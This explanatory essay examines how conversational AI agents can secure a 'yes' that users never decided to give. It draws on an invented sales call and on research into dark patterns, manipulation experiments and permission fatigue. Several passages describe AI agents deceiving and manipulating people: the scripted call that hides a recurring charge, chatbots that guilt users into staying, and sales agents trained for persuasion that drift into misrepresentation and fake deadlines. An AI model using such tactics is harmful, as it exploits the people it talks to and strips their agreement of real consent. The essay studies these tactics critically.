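# Could persuasive AI agents extract consent that users do not mean to give?

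## What does it mean to give consent without meaning to?

A conversational agent is an AI program that talks with people by text or voice and can take actions, such as placing an order or charging a card. Companies use these agents to sell, advise and take payment, and criminals use them for fraud. Since the software can treat a click, a typed "ok" or a spoken "yes" as an instruction, a short exchange may leave someone with a debt, a subscription or a permission that is hard to undo. Often the person wanted that result, but sometimes they hadn't decided to accept it and said "yes" because they misunderstood, were lied to or wanted to end the call.

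Suppose Dana calls a photo-storage company because her pictures have stopped uploading. A voice agent fixes the fault in two minutes and mentions that she can have the premium plan free for thirty days. Dana, relieved and getting ready to leave, says "okay, sure". The company already has her card details from an earlier purchase, so she doesn't have to read out a number or press a button. On day thirty-one it starts charging her $15 a month, and when she eventually notices and complains, it has a recording of her saying yes.

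### Assent and consent

Assent is the outward sign of agreement, such as a click, an "ok", or Dana's "okay, sure". It is supposed to show consent, which is a person's actual decision to accept an obligation or grant a permission. The recording proves that Dana assented, but it is only evidence of what she had in mind, which determines whether she consented to the monthly charge. If she never decided to accept the charge but the company can still hold her to it, this is a case of unmeant consent.

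Many people, including many lawyers, use "consent" and "assent" interchangeably. In *Consent and Disagreement*, the contract scholar Bagchi (2024) uses "consent" for what contract law calls assent, because that is how people talk. Medical ethicists have been more careful, perhaps because hospital staff used to speak of "consenting the patient" when they meant getting a signature on a form. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization: a person intentionally authorizes someone to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. She must understand that she is taking on responsibility for the act and giving someone else the authority to carry it out. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order assents without authorizing anything.

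The other kind of consent is consent that is effective under an institution's rules, whatever the patient was thinking. Each kind can exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, agrees to give her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is ineffective. Dana may have done the reverse, giving a yes that satisfies the company's procedure without authorizing anything.

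Institutions have good reasons to judge consent by its outward signs. Rules about what the person seeking consent must do and disclose are easier to monitor and enforce than rules about what the other person understood. Bagchi adds that the party who receives a yes usually has little direct knowledge of how well informed or considered it was, and the person who gave it may be the only one who knows. If obligations depended on private understandings, any contract could be disputed on grounds that nobody else could check, and a seller could hardly rely on an order when shipping goods. Courts therefore look to what the parties communicated, which lawyers call the objective theory of contract. The drawback is that people can be bound by agreements they did not mean to make. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, states that a person's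 conduct may manifest assent "even though he does not in fact assent" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Assent*). Such a contract may be voidable, which means that it binds until the wronged party chooses to cancel it.

Treating an outward sign as consent works best when people seldom give the sign without deciding to consent. A signature on paper comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but "Okay, sure" does not, because people also say it to be polite, to show that they are listening, or to move a conversation along. In one of three experiments that Sommers and Bohns (2026) report in *Forms of Commitment*, people thought that spoken consent bound them less firmly than written consent in several areas of life. Dana may therefore think she has said something casual while the company records it as an agreement. Asking for consent in writing has a drawback too. When the same researchers asked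 laboratory participants to allow an unrestricted search of their smartphones, those asked in writing reported feeling more pressure to agree than those asked aloud.

### How the two come apart

Dana's call could go wrong in six ways, and one call may combine several of them.

- She does not know that she is agreeing to anything. The agent says it will "pop you onto premium while we sort this out", she takes that for a step in the repair, and her "okay, sure" means that she is still on the line.
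- She knows about the trial and misses a material term, one that would matter to her decision. Here it is the monthly charge, which the agent left out or rattled off with the rest of the conditions.
- She believes something false. The agent has told her that the trial stops by itself.
- She yields to pressure. The agent repeats the offer four times and warns that it disappears when she hangs up, and she says yes to get off the phone.
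- The agent manipulates her without telling a lie. It has noticed that many of the pictures show her late mother, and it dwells on how it would feel to lose them before it brings up the premium plan.
- She agrees to one thing and the company holds her to another. She accepted a month of extra storage, and the company has enrolled her in a package that includes photo printing and lets it use her pictures in advertisements.

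*You Knew What You Were Getting Into* (Schlund and Bohns, 2025) gives a real example of that last kind. In the early 2000s, Verizon New England required employees to use company phones with GPS, which let the firm track them on and off company property. Someone who accepts a work phone has agreed to something, but the dispute is over how much. Bagchi expects the receiver of consent to interpret an unclear scope in their own favour, and a company that writes its agent's script is well placed to do that.

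How much a person must know and think before their consent should count depends on what is at stake. Bagchi gives the example of lending a neighbour a rake, which needs little deliberation; an activity that could lead to someone losing their home needs more. A free trial feels as minor as lending a rake, but the obligation attached to it may last for years. A customer who gives the offer that little thought is responding to the word "free".

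Pressure is harder to classify than ignorance, because a person under pressure often knows the terms. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in AI models, includes two tactics that would fit Dana's call. False urgency imposes a deadline that leaves no time to reflect or check. Emotional blackmail induces guilt by implying that a refusal will hurt family members or waste other people's efforts. If Dana says yes only to end the call, she hasn't made a decision about paying $15 a month. If she thinks "fine, I'll pay the fifteen dollars to be rid of this", she has accepted the charge, and her complaint is about how the company got her to accept it.

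False belief looks like the clearest case. As the philosopher Joel Feinberg put it, someone who mistakes arsenic for table salt and sprinkles it on her eggs has chosen something other than what she meant to choose. The traditional legal view is also that material deception defeats consent, but most members of the public disagree. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American survey respondents more than two dozen scenarios involving surgery, police searches, contracts and other matters. Large majorities thought that people tricked into agreeing had still given valid consent, although respondents largely accepted that coercion and incapacity invalidate it. Sommers infers that victims of deception may fail to complain because they believe they have signed their rights away. A company that receives few complaints could therefore still have many customers in Dana's position.

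### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Consent is not always suspect when an agent has worked to obtain it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, classifies the ways an AI system can influence someone. It defines "persuasion" broadly, as any influence on belief or action that the person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation, and coercion as separate from persuasion.

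| Form of influence | How it works | What the agent might tell Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | "Your free plan is nearly full. Premium is $15 a month after the first thirty days." |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making | "Imagine waking up tomorrow and every picture of your mother is gone." |
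| Deception | Instils a false belief | "The trial stops by itself, there's nothing to cancel." |
| Coercion | Uses threats or other incentives that the person cannot resist | "Accept, or I delete the account tonight." |

On this account, an argument that the listener cannot follow is not rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of using technical terms that mean nothing to the audience, which they treat as disguised manipulation. Reading out renewal conditions at double speed would seem to count as disguised manipulation too.

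They also separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if things turn out well, and honest argument can lead to a bad result. Whether someone consented is likewise separate from whether the result is good for them. Dana might be better off with the premium plan even though she never agreed to pay for it, or she might knowingly agree to a plan that wastes her money.

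The disputed line is the one between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice" because real conversations mix the two. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

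No definition of manipulation fits all the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main candidates. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target will almost certainly notice them. If it has to involve a trick, peer pressure doesn't count either. But if every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers conclude that the word covers a family of tactics with no sharp boundary.

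In sales, this matters most for framing. "Free for thirty days" and "$15 a month, first month free" describe the same offer, and the agent has to choose some wording. A defender of the company could argue that no wording is neutral, so choosing the attractive one cannot be manipulation. The encyclopedia entry answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out through the closing doors. The example shows that a deliberate choice of framing needs its own justification, but it does not settle which framings have one.

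Software also raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose a company lets its agent try thousands of phrasings and keep whichever sells the most, and the winners turn out to play on fear, though nobody chose that. Philosophers have proposed that manipulation needs no intent, that the agent manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care. The choice among these views hardly matters for Dana's consent, because her state of mind is the same on all of them. It is enough to call influence manipulative when it works by bypassing someone's reasoning or exploiting a weakness in it, whether or not the agent says anything false.

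### Whom the agent serves

In a friendly conversation, users can easily forget the deployer, the company or person that puts an agent to work and sets its goals. Dana's agent helped her with the uploads, but it was also there to make a sale for the seller that deployed it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues, describes this as a gap between stated intent, such as helping or informing, and hidden intent, such as upselling or keeping a customer from leaving.

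An agent may instead serve the user. Suppose Dana tells her own assistant to "sort out my photo storage", and it accepts the trial for her. She now has a subscription that she did not decide to take, even though nobody persuaded her. Such an assistant also does not always act only in the user's interest. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among the outsiders who can shape an agent's behaviour through contract terms, default settings or commercial incentives.

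Or the agent may serve an attacker, who could imitate the photo company's voice line or plant instructions that take over Dana's own assistant. She may not be able to hear the difference. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed AI assistants to steer users towards poor decisions, and the assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. A detector built on language models and limited to a yes-or-no verdict missed 73% of the malicious assistants on average. Scoring manipulation on a scale cut the miss rate to 20%. The users were also simulated, so the study is better evidence about detectors than about people.

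### Dark patterns, and a test for consent

A dark pattern is a design that leads people into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. Familiar examples on screens include a box that the seller has ticked in advance and a "no thanks" link in pale grey. In conversation, an agent might ask one question that covers both the repair and the trial, or treat every answer short of a flat refusal as a yes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) mentions DarkBench, a benchmark that looks for such designs in the output of language models, including sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. One can judge a design to be a dark pattern without knowing what any particular customer was thinking. The definition also covers more than unmeant consent, because Dana may mean to make a choice that she would not otherwise have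 made.

A person who says yes means to consent only if they have decided to accept that particular obligation. Dana may have decided to take the trial but not the subscription, so each has to be judged separately. Whether the plan was good value and whether the agent behaved well are different questions.

Later regret alone does not show that consent was missing. If Dana heard "$15 a month after thirty days", thought it fair and then forgot to cancel, she consented, even if the charge annoys her. Her memory may also mislead her, because, as Bagchi notes, a fact that was not salient when someone agreed can later seem like something the agreement depended on. If many customers cancelled just after the first charge, that would be better evidence of missing consent, since it would suggest that they had not known the charge was coming.

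The test's result is least comfortable when manipulation has worked well. Suppose Dana understood the price and accepted it because the agent had greatly inflated her fear for her pictures. She did decide, but she may not have authorized the charge by Faden and Beauchamp's stricter standard, which also requires substantial freedom from control by others. How much control is too much is a question of degree. Her best complaint is probably that the company should have to release her from the agreement, not that she never made it.

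## How can a conversation produce a yes that the user did not decide to give?

A web form would show Dana the premium plan, its price and the button to accept it on pages the company had fixed in advance. Dana could reread them before clicking, and a regulator could look at the same pages later. Forms can also bury terms in pale print or behind a link, but a careful reader can still find them. A conversational agent makes up its sentences during the conversation. No page has to show the price, two customers may hear different versions of the offer, and Dana can't scroll back on a voice call.

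Talking does have one advantage over a form. If Dana asks what the plan costs after thirty days, an honest agent can tell her in one sentence, but she has to know there is something to ask about.

### What "okay" can mean

A spoken "okay" can mean many things other than agreement, so it is weaker evidence of consent than a click on a button marked "Start paid plan". In *Affirmative Cue Words in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Gravano, Hirschberg and Beňuš (2012) studied about nine hours of talk between pairs of Americans playing computer games. Three annotators sorted every "okay", "mm-hm" and similar word into one of ten functions. Of 2,265 uses of "okay", they classed 1,092 as plain agreement and another 283 as agreement that also opened or closed a topic, about 61% in total. In 543 cases the speaker was only starting a new topic. In 120 the word was a backchannel, a signal that means only "I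 hear you, please continue". More than four in five uses of "mm-hm" and "uh-huh" were backchannels.

Nobody in those games was selling anything, so the proportions may differ on a sales call. Even the "agreement" category is broader than accepting an offer, because it includes believing what the other person has just said. *Okay as a neutral acceptance token in German conversation* (Oloff, 2019) describes a similar distinction among German speakers, who use "okay" to accept information without agreeing with it.

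People usually work out which "okay" they have heard from the context and from how the speaker's voice sounds at the end, the two cues that Gravano and colleagues found most useful. A written transcript doesn't record the voice. If the photo company's agent works from a transcript, or the company stores only a transcript, some of the evidence about what Dana meant is lost.

### A call, turn by turn

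The following version of Dana's call is invented. The agent says nothing false in it.

1. "Your uploads are working again," the agent says. "Your free storage was nearly full." Dana says, "Oh, okay." She is taking in the news, and there is no offer yet for her to accept.
2. "I'll put you on premium so it doesn't happen again. The first thirty days are free." Dana says, "Mm-hm." The agent has announced the plan as the next step in the repair instead of asking whether she wants it, and her "mm-hm" probably means "go on".
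3. "Shall I send the confirmation by text or email?" Dana says, "Email's fine." The question presupposes that she has taken the plan. Either answer seems to accept it, and to refuse she would have to interrupt and go back a step.
4. Dana asks, "Do I have to pay for this?" The agent replies, "There's nothing to pay today." She asked about the plan and got a true answer about today.
5. "You have some lovely pictures of your mother in here, and it would be awful to lose them. After the trial, premium renews at the standard rate on the card we have. Is there anything else I can help with?" Dana says, "No, that's everything." The agent has put the renewal between a worry and an unrelated question, and her "no" answers the question.
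6. "So you're happy to go ahead with premium?" Dana says, "Okay, sure." Anyone who hears only this last exchange will hear a clear request and a clear yes.

The agent never mentions $15. To discover that she will have to pay, Dana has to combine the free month in turn 2 with the renewal in turn 5 and discount the reassurance she got in between. On a form, a short summary above the button could put these facts together for her. She could have asked about the rate when she heard about the renewal in turn 5, but she had already asked about paying one turn earlier, and the agent steered her away from the answer.

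If she had refused at turn 6, the agent could have asked again with a new reason, and a single acceptance would have settled the matter. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of giving in to each request. After four requests, the chance that she has given in at least once is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The 10% is invented, and a real customer's chance of giving in may fall with each request as she becomes more stubborn, or rise as she gets tired. A human salesperson's working time limits how long it is worth asking, whereas an agent can keep asking at very little cost.

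Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, already pressure users to stay. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) cites a study in which these chatbots responded to 37% of users' attempts to leave by appealing to guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics increased chatting after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. Staying to talk is different from agreeing to pay, but Dana also said yes while she was trying to leave.

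Dana's agent had just fixed her uploads, so by turn 2 she had reason to treat it as a competent technician. She got no signal when it began to sell. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, have warned companies about "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much because it seems neutral. Their guidance also tells companies not to use a customer's relationship with a bot to push sales, as Culp, Harned and Rovai summarize in *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*. Telling people that they are talking to software may not be enough to protect them. Joshi and colleagues cite decades of research suggesting that people can know this and still respond to the software socially.

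The remark about Dana's mother shows how an agent can use a customer's history to persuade that customer. A form might show everyone the same warning about lost pictures, but an agent can pick the worry most likely to sway one person, or repeat whatever worked on her last time. It might also use that history to tell Dana, correctly, that her library will outgrow the free plan in March.

### Patterns that affect payments and permissions

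Joshi and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. Their taxonomy has 37 patterns in five groups. The patterns below relate most directly to spending money and granting permissions.

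| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured selling | Repeats an offer, sets a deadline or flatters the customer | Persistent banners urging users to unlock a premium version |
| Bait and switch | Attracts people with one thing, then delivers something worse or asks for money | A companion app sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open |
| Sneaky purchase | Adds an item or a recurring charge without the customer's explicit action | None yet in chatbots, though agents that shop for users bring it closer |
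| Price comparison prevention | Bundles features so that customers struggle to compare prices | Hypothetical: confusing tiers that mix memory, personas and safety features |
| Payment to avoid negative consequences | Makes people pay to keep what they already have | Hypothetical: a threat to delete stored memories unless the user upgrades |
| Bad defaults | Starts with a setting that favours the company | Training on users' chats unless they find the setting and turn it off |
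| Privacy Zuckering | Draws out more information than people meant to share | Asking for room dimensions and a budget after a question about furniture |
| Coercion | Makes access depend on handing over data | A researcher lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's data-consent option |
| Reduced friction | Makes one choice easy and pushes the alternative into the background | A bold "keep chatting" button next to a faint, vaguely worded way out |

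A user can accept a sneaky purchase or a bad default without making any decision, so these two patterns directly produce consent that the user did not mean to give. Pressured selling and threats of loss more often lead the user to make a real decision, but for reasons the company should not have given them. Reduced friction can have either effect, depending on whether the user notices the other option.

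The taxonomy lists possibilities but does not measure how common they are. It concentrates on chatbots that people use for companionship and emotional support, and covers sales calls less. Some entries are debatable. Joshi and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can be helpful, and a furniture adviser does need to know the size of the room. Whether asking for it is a dark pattern depends largely on what the company does with the measurements, which the user cannot see from the conversation.

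### When approving becomes automatic

An assistant that works for the user can also get a yes that the user did not think about. Many assistants ask for permission before they act, and a busy one may ask dozens of times a day. Almost every request is harmless, so the user learns to approve without reading. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to something familiar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

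The best measurements come from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They evidently can say no when a request is less routine and gives them something to judge, although plans may also need correcting more often than commands do.

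Anthropic then ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which is consistent with habituation. But habituation cannot be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers missed the command even near the beginning. The testers also knew that their own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

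People who tire of requests often switch them off. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A user may click "don't ask again" to get rid of an interruption, but the software treats the click as permission for actions the user has not seen yet. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers not to mistake repeated approvals for a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue.

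A user who reads every request may still not learn what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do. One such request looked like a routine installation, but approving it let a script run any code it contained. A shopping assistant that asks "Continue with this booking?" would leave its user equally uninformed if the booking included a membership that renews automatically.

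In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they spent about eight seconds on each. Twelve of them approved $12 of travel insurance they had never requested, and eleven approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

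A second group of 35 first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and for three other kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Among the people asked about each purchase, 61% approved the insurance and 61% approved the lounge pass. This group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, so fatigue does not explain why its members approved more. Part of the difference may be due to recruitment, because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group. No real money was at stake, and some people may have decided on the spot that insurance was a good idea. Approving something unrequested therefore covers both deliberate choices and cases in which someone pressed "approve" without thinking.

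Asking for approval more often could even make an assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer whose attention wears out a little with each decision. In the model, an assistant that asks five times a day can produce better results than one that asks five hundred times, because the reviewer still has attention left for the dangerous request. This result comes from a model, not a study of reviewers at work, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured among its testers.

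### How unclear wording wins without anyone choosing it

The photo company can cause Dana's mistake without anyone planning it. Suppose it tries two scripts on similar customers and keeps the one that gets more sign-ups. The question-and-answer service JustAnswer made this kind of comparison with two chatbot messages. The photo company would count a customer who wants premium at $15 a month the same as one who thinks the trial ends by itself. If a vaguer script signs up more customers who misunderstand the trial and loses none who want premium, the company keeps it, and the employee who picks it may see only that it gets more sign-ups.

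Training can do the same thing in smaller steps. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics. Another model played customers who compared two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the seller on the pitch most customers preferred. They did not reward false statements and instructed the models to stay truthful. After one version of this training, a Llama model's pitches beat those of the untrained version in about 56% of comparisons. Human judges preferred the trained model's pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%.

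That is a rise of about three pitches in a thousand, which sounds smaller than the paper's headline of a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales. The two headline figures also come from different training methods. In the other model, Qwen, misrepresentation rose by a larger proportion but sales barely improved, so it is unclear whether false claims made the pitches sell. The experiment does show that misrepresentation can increase without anyone asking for it. It is probably of little use for judging wording like that of Dana's agent, because El and Zou looked for claims that departed from the product description and her agent made none.

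In longer exchanges, the tactics can become easier to recognize. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimized seller agents to get the best price in negotiations with simulated buyers. Some agents began inventing deadlines, telling buyers that the price would rise unless they committed within five rounds. Others made false claims about the product's condition or demand for it. The optimization rewarded the seller's payoff, and these tactics were one way to raise it.

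A simple model shows when a vague script pays. Suppose that it brings in M mistaken buyers on top of the customers who would have bought under a clear script, and that it drives none of those customers away. Each sale is worth v to the company. A share r of the mistaken buyers complain, and each complaint costs the company c in refunds, staff time and anything else that follows. The company gains Mv from the extra sales and loses Mrc on complaints, so its extra profit is

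M(v − rc).

In an invented example, the vague script produces 30 mistaken buyers, the seller gains $40 per sale, a quarter of these buyers complain, and each complaint costs the seller $40. Complaints then cost an expected $10 per mistaken buyer, which leaves $30 of profit on each, or $900 in total. The script loses money on these buyers only if a complaint costs more than $160, which is the gain per sale divided by the complaint rate (v/r).

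In this example, a complaint costs the company as much as it gained from the sale, so it could return that gain to everyone who complains and still keep $900 from the people who don't. Under the model's assumptions, refunds on request can remove the incentive by themselves only if every mistaken buyer asks for one. The fewer buyers complain, the more each complaint has to cost the company to remove the incentive. If only one in ten complained, that threshold would rise from $160 to $400. Complaints may well be rare if Sommers is right about why deceived customers keep quiet.

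The assumption that no informed customers leave favors the vague script, because some people distrust an offer without a clear price and hang up. With the same invented numbers, each lost customer costs the company $40, so the script would no longer pay off once it drove away 23 of them. A company that values its reputation might also set c far above the cost of a refund.

These costs affect the company's choice of script only if someone counts them before the choice is made. Dana's first charge arrives on day thirty-one, so a two-week test would end before she had anything to complain about, and the company would compare the scripts on sign-ups alone.

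## How strongly do AI agents steer purchases and other decisions in experiments?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers give people a choice, let an AI system argue for one option, and count how many take it. They don't measure how many of those people understood what they were choosing. The count is still relevant to consent, because an agent that can easily change what people choose may also be good at getting them to agree carelessly. But people can decide to accept something that an agent talked them into, so the share who follow the agent is not the share who gave consent they did not mean to give.

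### Choosing a sponsored book

The most detailed shopping experiments come from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They ran two preregistered studies, filing their predictions before collecting data, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so chance alone would lead people to a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

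Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time: DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and what participants knew about the promotion.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book after learning of the promotion |
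|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points |

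Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade caused a large jump, which was similar for all five models. The deployer's instructions therefore mattered much more than the chat format or the choice of model.

Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes that could reliably detect a difference of about ten points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They also tested the labelled chatbot in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled persuasive one, which they did not run again for comparison.

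For the detection score, participants said after choosing whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who noticed some then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of those books that were really sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. With the ordinary persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% in the table. Most people missed the promotion, but those who noticed it could usually tell which books the chatbot favoured. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% reported bias.

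The score of 35.1% for the labelled chatbot is harder to interpret. Some participants may have seen the labels but still answered that they noticed no bias, because they did not consider open advertising to be bias. The score therefore does not establish that two-thirds of participants overlooked the labels.

The chatbots rarely needed fabrication, which was only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book on average, praised it more warmly and connected it to what the reader had said. It described the other books flatly or added caveats to them, and these ways of playing down the alternatives were most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. This is a correlation, since the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, and a hesitant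 reader may have prompted more of them. Still, an agent can influence a decision a lot without saying anything false by choosing which facts to emphasize, as Dana's did when it talked about losing her pictures and left out the $15.

### Did people want the books they chose?

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group, and none of the differences between groups was significant. This suggests that the chatbot had not merely worn people down, since they would probably have given up the book more often than other participants if it had. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups, so most people who had first chosen the book still wanted it.

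These results count against the most alarming reading of the 61.2% figure. If people stand by a choice after learning how they were influenced, it is hard for them to argue that the choice wasn't theirs. The chatbot often seems to have persuaded readers to choose a book they were content with. Readers in the chat groups also rated the shopping experience more highly than those who used search.

These results are only partly reassuring. About two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so most of them cared little about their choice. It may be easy for a chatbot to change a decision when so little depends on it. Only about 35% kept the book to begin with, so a fall of five points means that roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, describes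 the first keep-or-cash result narrowly, as no significant decline in that one measured outcome. The choice shows whether a reader valued the book at more than $1, but not whether they would have preferred a book that the chatbot had played down.

More importantly for consent, nobody paid for anything. Participants thought they were choosing a free book, and they were right about the terms. (Because of logistical problems, they eventually received the price of the book instead, but nobody knew that while choosing.) The study therefore measures steered choice, not unmeant consent. If its results carried over to photo storage, they would suggest that an agent could get Dana to prefer the premium plan to the basic one, but we still wouldn't learn whether she knew that premium cost $15 a month.

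### Steering people towards a bad choice

A sponsored book is probably about as good as any other, so a reader loses little by taking it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested options meant to be bad for the person. Its 233 participants were assigned to either financial or emotional decisions, and each was given three hypothetical scenarios with one best option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, went well beyond what the person needed or encouraged dependence.

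Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a second version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, but those above match the effect sizes the paper reports.

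Those effect sizes use Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

The difference between the manipulative agent and the neutral one, measured by Cohen's h, was 0.68 in both kinds of decision. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. For the version with the list of tactics, h was 0.64 and 0.67, so the list did not increase the effect. A deployer may only have to give an agent a goal, without telling it which tactics to use.

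People moved towards bad options in 28.3% of cases even after talking to the neutral agent, which was trying to help. Without that comparison group, the manipulative agent would appear to have caused about twice as many bad choices as it did. However, people switched to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases after talking to the neutral agent, compared with about 5% after talking to either manipulative agent.

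Participants were choosing for imaginary situations, so they may have been more willing to go along than people risking their own money, who might check more carefully. But they were also asked to pay attention, whereas Dana was trying to get off the phone.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with small sums of money at stake, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one after either talking to an AI that favoured one of the funds or reading one-sided information cards. They could then keep a small bonus, worth $1 or £1 in the Western samples, or stake some of it on the strategy they had chosen. Among those who read the cards, 52% staked money, compared with 60% of those whose AI had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, and 62% of those whose AI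 was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

An increase of eight to ten points is much smaller than those in the book and hypothetical-choice experiments. The test was also stricter, because it compared the AI with cards that were persuasive too. In the health studies, about 10% of people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, with no significant difference between the AI and the cards. The AI had no significant effect on donations to a campaign group either. An AI's effect on one kind of decision is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

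Participants believed that a staked bonus could double, stay the same or halve, so staking it was not obviously a mistake. They also took a quiz on how the stake worked before they decided. The quiz makes sense in a study of persuasion, but it removes much of the misunderstanding that a study of consent would need to observe.

### Whether people notice

Only about one in five readers noticed the persuading chatbot's bias, but people can recognize manipulation much more often when asked to look for it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (*The Siren Song of LLMs*, 2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who already used chatbots. For each of 11 conversational dark patterns, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral one side by side, and said whether either felt manipulative. They recognized 7.5 of the 11 on average, with individual scores ranging from two to 11.

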